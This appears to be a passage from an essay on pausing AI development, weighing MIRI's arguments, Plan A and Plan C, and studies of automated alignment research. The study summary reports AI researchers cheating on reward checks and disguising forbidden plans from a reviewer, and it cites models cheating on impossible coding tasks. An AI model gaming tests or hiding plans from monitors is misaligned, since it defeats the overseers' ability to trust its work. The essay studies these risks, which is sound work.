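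Officials might also make the opposite mistake and never lift the restrictions. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* puts the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10 and 50 per cent. An agency that exists to prevent AI development would have little to gain from declaring its work finished. If it approved a dangerous system, everyone might die, whereas the people who died because a cure came too late would be hard to identify. MIRI does not want an indefinite pause, but it would not control the agency.

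Governments could reduce this risk by giving the halt a fixed term, such as the ten years of the hardwired pause, and requiring a new agreement to extend it. They would then have to justify each extension publicly. But every country would know when the race might resume, and would have reason to prepare by stockpiling chips and training engineers.

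## Should the pause come now, or once AI can help with the research?

If governments can sustain a pause for only about ten years, they have to choose when to start it. People who expect AI to become good at alignment research would wait until it does, then pause and use thousands of AIs to do that research. Those who expect the AIs to fail see no reason to wait and want to pause now.

When someone wants the pause to start depends on what they doubt about alignment research. Someone who doubts only that there is enough time has the most to gain from waiting until AI can help, because it could supply huge amounts of fast, cheap research. Someone who doubts the method has less to gain, because AIs doing the research would still be experimenting on systems too weak to overpower anyone. Someone who thinks people cannot recognise a correct solution would not trust them to recognise one an AI found.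 In every case, waiting risks letting developers build something dangerous before anyone stops them.

### The case for waiting

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to an immediate halt in his September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that stopping the leading companies would give slower ones time to catch up, so more companies would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses this by calling for every country to join, which would stop the slower companies too. But if the treaty later broke down, the race MacAskill fears could still follow.

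The most detailed plan for a later pause comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready. The group's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

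The two countries reach their deal in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they cap AI at about the level of top human experts. They then pause completely until 2040 while researchers refine alignment, and move on to superintelligence only after that. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, describe a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They say the extra decade would also be used to spread power widely and keep the process reversible. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

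MIRI would not allow what happens from 2030 to 2035 in the Plan A scenario. AI at the level of top experts is roughly what Carlsmith calls an alignment MVP, and Plan A's supporters are betting that such systems would be safe enough to run and good enough to help with alignment research. The scenario also discusses a Plan S, which relies on a global pause. One reader understood the main argument against Plan S to be that the agreement would eventually break down and the race would restart at breakneck speed. Another asked why Plan S did not include human intelligence enhancement.

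A later pause might help enhancement too. AI models built just before it could speed up research on gene editing or brain emulation, and scientists could keep using them after training stopped. In the race model, if governments slow AI tenfold immediately and enhancement has a 20-year lead time, enhancement has a 34 per cent chance of arriving before superintelligence. The table shows how much faster enhancement would have to progress after its lead time to keep that chance if the slowdown started later.

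| Slowdown starts after | Speed-up needed to keep a 34% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 6 times |
| 4 years | No speed-up is enough |

On these invented numbers, a one-year wait could easily be worthwhile, but a four-year wait could not. Better models might also shorten the lead time, but they could not make children grow up faster, so this would mostly help emulation and methods that work on adults.

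The table assumes that superintelligence takes five years to arrive on average, and some forecasters now expect it sooner. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people changed their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how much AI is accelerating AI research. Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their forecasts too much. But if Kokotajlo is right, Plan A's 2029 deal would come too late, and people who want to pause shortly before the danger would have to start almost immediately.

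### The case for stopping now

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough, there is no good time to pause and use it. And if nobody can check its work, even a perfectly timed pause would not produce a solution people have reason to trust.

Mowshowitz is just as harsh about asking AI to do people's "alignment homework". In *The Curve Bends You*, he writes that alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even if it means well, and that each generation of AI would amplify the mistakes of the one before.

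Another argument for stopping early does not depend on what AI researchers can do. Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about a technology that could do them so much good. If she is right, governments could correct the mistake of stopping too early, but might not get the chance to correct the mistake of stopping too late. Bostrom's estimate of 62 million deaths a year shows that even a temporary early pause could still do great harm.

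### A test with automated researchers

The best evidence so far on what AI can contribute to alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing what the user wants).

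For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the researchers read one another's results before trying again. The rules forbade them to train on test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

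The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The researchers tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

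The automated researchers reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the researchers had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the gains also appeared in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, the failures did not disappear, and in two comparisons on sycophancy the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

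Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated researchers' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. The difference in cost may matter more, since an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees and a human cost $150.

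In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This trial is closer to what automated alignment would require, because a weaker AI was improving the behaviour of a stronger one.

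These results show that AI can do some useful alignment research before it can overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is about AI that could solve the whole problem, a much harder task. The automated researchers mostly built on published techniques, and 98 per cent of their proposals on sycophancy and 95 per cent of those on power seeking used the same general approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel proposals, the winning method did much better in the audit on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Anyone who thinks the field lacks the right theory would want much more originality than this.

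The study is also a reason not to wait. Opus 4.8 already exists, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to safe, current AI applications. Half an hour on one of the study's chips is at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so even 1,600 such runs combined would use less computation than the draft allows in a single run without approval. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the work counted as banned research on better training methods. If they allowed it, people could still use automated researchers during a pause that began today, but not the better ones that developers might otherwise have built later.

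### Checking what nobody can measure

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why success there may not carry over to the rest of alignment. They set aside the danger that AIs doing the research might deliberately sabotage it, and argue that even AIs with no hidden goals could produce a convincing safety assessment that was disastrously wrong.

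In the plan that critics object to, people and one generation of AI estimate the risk that the next generation is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new AI and have it help assess its own successor. If each assessment independently had a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations would be about 40 per cent.

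Two parts of such an assessment are especially hard to check. Researchers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to seize power and see what it does, so they have to interpret indirect tests. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make both problems worse. If developers train it to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. It may also make mistakes no human would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is for scheming.

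The August study offers mild evidence of this danger. Its monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

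AI models may cheat more often when a task has no honest solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks. An AI asked for a complete solution to alignment might also face an impossible task, and its reviewers would have no known solution to check its answer against.

MIRI's reply is therefore more convincing about the whole problem than about its parts. People can check whether an AI has made a model less sycophantic, but not yet whether a hundred such successes would make a superintelligence safe. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train AI on tasks that are easy to check and try to predict whether the skill will carry over to tasks that are harder to check, or they could divide the hard tasks into small steps, as Christiano proposes. Both are unsolved research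 problems. A pause could give people time to work on them, and current AI could help with the experiments.

### What the calls for pacing would buy

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 wanted governments to be able to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second part on what AI legislation should include. Zvi also reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help people understand and pace progress.

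Anthropic had already said in June that slowing down could let society and alignment research keep up. In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi gives a less flattering explanation. He thinks the companies plan to fix the ordinary faults of current AI and then have that AI work out the rest of alignment, but now fear that progress is too fast for them to finish even the first step. Slowing down would give them time to finish it, though Zvi would rather they abandoned the plan.

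Pacing therefore appeals mainly to people whose only doubt is whether there is enough time. It offers less to people who expect automated research to fail, unless governments also use the time to build the means to enforce a halt. The two groups can still campaign together for monitoring and outside evaluators, since both need them.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started an argument about what people worried about AI should ask for. He had recommended Plan A to his readers in July, in *Introducing Plan A*. His new post, *Against SURA*, criticised the idea that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Zvi quotes his definition of SURA, which applies to anyone who takes alignment seriously. Under it, companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, employees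 should quit whatever their role, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing.

Alexander still prefers a global pause, but he thinks it probably will not happen and that a large share of humanity's chance of survival comes from a fallback he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), companies that take alignment seriously first extend their lead over those that do not. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and concentrate on making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up. Plan C therefore also includes a pause, but it comes late and can last only as long as these companies stay ahead.

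In Zvi's summary, Alexander worries that actions that make a global pause more likely can ruin Plan C. For example, if the most careful people leave AI companies, less careful people will make the decisions when superintelligence is close. How much this matters depends on how likely Plan C was to work in the first place. In the invented example below, a campaign for SURA reduces Plan C's chance of success by a third. The last row shows how likely a global pause would have to become for the campaign to do more good than harm.

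| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with a global pause | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of survival under Plan C | 70% | 5% |
| Chance of a global pause without the campaign | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a global pause needed to justify the campaign | 58% | 16% |

The damage to Plan C matters far less to the pessimist, who had little to lose. But someone who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right would need the campaign to raise the chance of a global pause to 42 per cent, much closer to the optimist's figure. A pessimist who admits to being unsure about alignment has good reason to protect Plan C as a fallback. Zvi considers this Alexander's strongest point and agrees that, given present uncertainty, much of the hope for survival lies in Plan C.

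The two disagree more about whether SURA would do the damage. Zvi accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA completely, but thinks reasonable versions adopted by some people would be more likely to help it than harm it. Alexander also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely, so it would be a bad strategy for pessimists too. Zvi replies that people who quit and explain why help to raise the alarm. He gives Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, part of the credit for alerting the public and Washington. But news also came out that summer that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so nobody can tell how much of the change Coxon caused.

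They also differ on how well Plan C could work. Alexander estimated the overall risk of doom at 25 per cent, and gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. In that case, the late pause central to Plan C would be very short.

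Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to the openly nationalist plan to win the race, because both call for people who think they are the good guys to build dangerous AI first. If several companies each believed they were the most careful, they would all speed up and none would gain the lead that Plan C depends on. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander answered that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is one agreed by the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree.

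In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, proposes a unilateral pause that would keep most of Plan C available. One company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if its rivals did not stop too. This would largely remove Alexander's concern about losing careful staff, and the company would mainly risk its lead. Irving also doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. They would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had met the condition, and he does not think companies tend to act on such evidence.

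## Is the position consistent?

Every plan for a pause assumes that somebody can use the extra time well. Critics object that people who think alignment research is hopeless can't consistently assume this. They argue that if the research is bound to fail, more time for it is worthless and a pause only delays disaster.

The objection that this position is inconsistent conflates two beliefs. "Alignment research will fail" can mean that today's researchers will not succeed with today's methods before superintelligence arrives, or that nobody will ever succeed. Only the second belief implies that more time for alignment research would be worthless. A doctor can think that no existing drug will save a patient and still want to keep the patient alive until someone develops a better one. The objection also assumes that the extra time would go to the research pessimists expect to fail, but many of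 them want to use it for something else.

### The argument in five steps

Once pessimists say exactly what they doubt, their argument runs as follows:

1. If nobody halts AI development, someone will build superintelligence before people know how to align it, and it will probably kill everyone.
2. What people lack is something they could gain with enough time, such as a better theory or greater ability.
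3. Governments could perhaps keep a halt in place for that long.
4. This chance of survival is worth more than a halt would cost, and more than any other plan offers.
5. People should pursue the plan that offers the most.

Therefore people should press for a halt that lasts until they have what they lack.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Its premises are also compatible, because the first describes what will happen without a halt, and the second and third describe what could happen with one. A critic can still reject any of them, but that would not show that the position is inconsistent. For example, someone who thinks governments could never sustain a halt would reject the third premise and consider the plan a bad bet.

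A simple formula keeps these two faults apart. Let s be the chance that humanity survives without a halt, h the chance that governments establish a halt that lasts long enough, and w the chance that people then use the time to remove the remaining danger. If either step fails, suppose the chance of survival goes back to s. Trying for a halt then raises the chance of survival by

gain = h × w × (1 − s)

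Critics who call the position inconsistent are in effect claiming that if s is very low, w must be zero. But s depends on what people can do in the next few years, and w on what they or their successors could do in several decades. If s is 5 per cent, h is 20 per cent and w is 30 per cent, the gain is 5.7 percentage points, which more than doubles the chance of survival. A critic who accepts those values of s and w but puts h at 0.1 per cent gets a gain of only 0.03 points. That critic has a strong reason to reject the plan as improbable, but has not shown that it is inconsistent.

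### Which uses of the time survive which doubt?

The value of w depends on what someone doubts and how they would use the time a pause provides. For each doubt, the table shows which uses of a pause are still worthwhile to someone who holds it. "Governance" here means developing ways to enforce the pause.

| Doubt about | Experiments on current models | New theory | Enhanced humans | Governance | Delay for its own sake |
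|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability | Little | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solvability | No | No | No | Yes, for a permanent ban | Yes |

If the doubt is about researchers' ability, experiments and theory keep some value because enhanced successors could build on them. In the first three rows, governance is useful mainly because it protects the time people need for something else.

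Yudkowsky and Soares hold all of the first three doubts. Only enhancement, governance and delay are compatible with all three, and their recommendations are close to these, so their plan is consistent with their doubts. MIRI's small remaining budget for technical research is consistent too, as long as its leaders aren't certain that their pessimism is right.

The last row is different because if alignment is not solvable, nothing learned during a halt would make it safe to resume, so the exit condition could never hold. *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* points out that the alignment research community would then be "not viable". *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence of impossibility would make an enforced pause the only rational course. In that case, however, people would need a permanent ban rather than a pause.

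In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" and add that humanity will need some other way out. They expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways of creating AI, or that some rogue group will get round a ban. If they are right, someone who thinks alignment is unsolvable can hope only for a long delay. A ban with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would last 50 years on average. People now alive would benefit greatly from those years, so it would be consistent to want them, but in this one case the critics are right that a halt only postpones the end.

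MIRI's leaders reject that row. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and the preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers to preventing it "under present conditions". Their plan needs a halt that can last for decades, though they admit it cannot last forever. These claims are consistent, because with the same 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse, a halt would probably last 20 years but has only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200. Yudkowsky and Soares think the halt could end in something better than its own collapse because they expect biotechnology to mature in the meantime.

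### Too careless to align AI but careful enough to ban it?

Pessimists often explain why alignment will fail by pointing to how people behave. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, gives two examples in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which responds to the philosopher's critical review. He recalls that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a computer with no internet connection, and that companies then raced to connect their strongest AIs to it. He adds that companies make safety commitments and drop them when they become inconvenient.

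*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, by Seth Herd, notes that MIRI's case rests heavily on human and social weaknesses like these. People could botch alignment even if it turns out to be fairly easy. Yet the same people, or at least the same institutions, would have to maintain a worldwide ban for decades.

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reader with a background in social science and national security finds the book's pessimism about AI jarring next to its "rosy optimism" about international cooperation. The reviewer compares the proposed treaty to the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which outlawed war about a decade before the Second World War. The reviewer also complains that the book never mentions the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to have a United Nations commission supervise all nuclear projects, after which the United States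 would destroy its own bombs. The plan failed, although the reviewer thinks its prospects were much better than those of an AI treaty today.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in Chapter 13 of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments already ban or heavily regulate many technologies. The notes to their draft treaty cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and START, a 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their nuclear arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 24 years after the failed Baruch Plan, so one failed attempt at control does not rule out a later success. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and governments may not have that long. Geoffrey Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

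The pessimists' reply depends less on precedents than on how many mistakes each task allows. If an inspector misses a hidden data centre this year, another may find it next year, and governments can tighten a rule that proves too weak. Developers who launch a misaligned superintelligence get no later chance to catch their mistake. If a secret project needed three years to build superintelligence, and inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of finding it in each of those years, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of catching it in time.

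This advantage is limited because a halt has to withstand every serious attempt to break it. It can recover from small failures, but one complete failure would be as final as a failed attempt at alignment. If countries or companies started ten such projects during the halt, inspectors would have only a 52 per cent chance of stopping them all.

One of Soares's reasons for pessimism sharpens the tension. In a passage that a commenter quotes under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he writes that his hope suffers because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits" of alignment. He does not expect most people to see that they need to solve these until it is too late. But if people will not see this in time, it is unclear why they would see in time that they have to stop.

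The commenter who answered for MIRI in the same discussion suggests that policymakers can justify a halt without confirming that humanity is generations away from solving alignment, which they would struggle to do. They can much more easily find strong evidence that nobody has solved it yet, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that most leaders of the field see a serious chance of not solving it in time. In the commenter's view, these conclusions are enough, and a politician can reach them without understanding the hard parts of the problem.

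An enforced halt would also remove one cause of the carelessness, the competition that Bensinger writes leads the more cautious companies to cut corners. The position is therefore consistent, since its supporters want people to refrain from something dangerous, with room to correct mistakes, rather than do something unprecedented at the first attempt. A halt would still require more sustained cooperation than governments have usually managed. The book may deserve the charge of "rosy optimism", but MIRI itself said in 2024 that policy work was "very unlikely to save us".

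### Do alignment plans face a stricter standard?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the automation company Mechanize, object that the book lacks the empirical evidence its title leads readers to expect. A related complaint is that pessimists apply their standards unfairly. They reject alignment plans because nobody can show that the plans would work, yet they support human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "very uncertain", and a treaty they do not expect to get.

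In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets alignment researchers a modest goal. He writes that he no longer cares what method they use, and that they will have solved alignment if there are any survivors. But he still needs convincing evidence that a plan would produce a powerful AI that "will not kill literally everyone".

The cost of failure can justify different standards. If a plan would bring a gain G when it succeeds and a loss L when it fails, both compared with waiting, it is worth trying when its chance of success is above

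L / (L + G)

The table applies this rule to three decisions, with invented values for the gains and losses.

| Decision | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a superintelligence now | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| Run a small trial of human enhancement | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Fund an alignment research project | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

A pessimist can therefore accept a doubtful enhancement trial and refuse a fairly promising launch under the same rule. Bensinger makes this point by arguing that anyone would stop their family from boarding a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

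He adds that people might have to board if it were the only plane leaving a war zone, although they would look desperately for another way out. The 99 per cent standard therefore makes sense only if waiting is reasonably safe. If a rival were certain to launch something worse next month, waiting would be deadly too, and a plan with an even chance of success might be the best one available. The standard thus depends on the third premise, that governments could keep a halt in place.

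The third row of the table is the awkward one for pessimists. A failed research project wastes money and creates some false hope, so it deserves at least as lenient a standard as a gene-editing trial. In his response to Bensinger, MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that all present alignment work, even with AI's help and some extra time, is so inadequate that only a global moratorium makes a meaningful difference. A commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that the work is sufficient.

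A company should be confident that alignment work is sufficient before it launches a superintelligence, and a funder should be confident that the work is useless before cutting it off. Someone who is sure of neither should fund the research and oppose the launch. A pessimist who held alignment research proposals, but not enhancement proposals, to the standard for launches would be applying a double standard.

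Treaties do not always deserve the lenient standard either. If a halt simply collapsed, the world might return to roughly the race it has now. But a treaty whose enforcement led to nuclear war, a risk Yudkowsky would accept, would have failed disastrously. The lenient standard also stops applying to enhancement at the last step, because governments would need as much confidence in a superintelligence designed by enhanced researchers as in any other.

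### How much pessimism does the argument need?

In the formula above, the gain from a halt shrinks as s rises. The commenter who answered for MIRI reasons this way, and would be much less keen on government intervention if they were not pessimistic about alignment research.

In another reply under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the commenter described a case in which an international halt would matter less to them. If AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, but hard to use for carrying out humanity's deepest values, they would prioritize using AI to prevent anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Their support for a halt therefore rests on a belief about what people can safely get AI to do.

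Bensinger's argument requires less pessimism. He thinks even a double-digit percentage chance of ruin is an extraordinary thing to accept. He also says that MIRI cares far more about agreement on policies, such as extensive monitoring of computing power, than about whether the risk is 20 to 50 per cent or much higher. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, replied that the book's central claim is nevertheless much stronger, namely that on current trends superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He and MacAskill do not think the book justifies that claim.

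MacAskill suggests the risk of an AI takeover is 1 to 40 per cent. He thinks a risk of that size calls for many measures at once, including ways to slow AI down at the crucial moment. He accepts that someone could logically put the risk at 10 per cent and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but says he knows nobody who does.

Under the formula, MacAskill and Bensinger could both be reasoning correctly. With h at 20 per cent and w at 50 per cent, trying for a halt gains 9.5 percentage points if the risk is 95 per cent, but only one point if the risk is 10 per cent. One per cent of the world's population is still about 80 million people, but the downsides of a halt, and of campaigning for one, could easily outweigh a gain of that size. MacAskill gives an example of a downside of campaigning. He once tried to interest a potential funder who could have doubled philanthropic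 spending on AI safety. That person equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea, and MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a large part of the reason.

### What should progress in alignment change?

Real progress would raise s, but it could also raise w, because researchers who had solved part of the problem would be more likely to finish it during a pause. The table shows how these effects might combine if the chance of a lasting halt stayed at 20 per cent.

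| State of alignment research | Survival without a halt (s) | Chance that the time is enough (w) | Gain from trying for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 5% | 30% | 5.7 points |
| Substantial progress | 30% | 70% | 9.8 points |
| Nearly solved | 90% | 95% | 1.9 points |

On these invented numbers, a pause is most valuable when researchers have partly solved alignment. Progress would weaken MIRI's argument for a pause, which relies on research failing, before it weakened the general case for one. Jan Leike of Anthropic holds a view close to the middle row. He told Transformer that a problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that people still have to do the work. According to Reed's summary, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might succeed but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superintelligent. Someone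 with either view could support a pause without believing that research is hopeless.

Apparent progress is weaker evidence of success for someone who doubts that people can recognise a solution. Suppose this person thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that researchers have solved alignment. They also think that a proposal that convinces the experts has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if alignment has been solved, and a 60 per cent chance if it hasn't. When such a proposal appears, they should raise their estimate from 5 per cent to only about 7. Someone who trusts the experts more, and puts the 60 per cent figure at 10 instead, should raise the estimate to about 32.

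A pessimist can therefore consistently be less impressed by apparent success than other people are. But if they thought a false solution was as likely to convince the experts as a true one, no proposal could make them any less pessimistic. Their view would still be consistent, but they could not claim that the field's record supported it.

Pessimists would be inconsistent if they counted every failure in their favour and ignored every success. Suppose a pessimist is 90 per cent sure that present methods will not work on superintelligence, but expects a new model to pass a safety test with 80 per cent probability, perhaps because it will recognise the test. A failure would be surprising and might raise their confidence to 98 per cent. A pass would then have to lower it to 88 per cent, because the two possible confidence levels, weighted by the probability of each result, must average 90 per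 cent. Each expected pass is weak evidence, but a long series of passes on different tests could lower their confidence substantially.

The *Mission and Strategy Update* says that if one of MIRI's old, "stereotypical" beliefs turns out to be wrong, MIRI should simply drop it. But the *Update* names no result that would show such a belief to be wrong. Bensinger asks more specific questions of people who hope that AI will help to solve alignment: what would convince them that their plan was failing, how early would they find out, and how long would governments then have to respond?

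Pessimists should answer the same question too, and Paul Christiano offers an example. According to Bensinger, Christiano put the chance that AI would take off abruptly at 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he then lost. A pessimist could similarly name a method for overseeing AI, predict how capable AI will be when the method fails, and say how much they would change their view if it still worked at that level.

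Such predictions would put MIRI's reputation at risk, and some of its supporters think they should. One commenter on the *Update* wrote that if MIRI proves wrong about how hard alignment is, people should trust it less on other subjects and give more weight to organisations that judged better. The commenter who answered for MIRI agreed and had already drafted almost the same reply.
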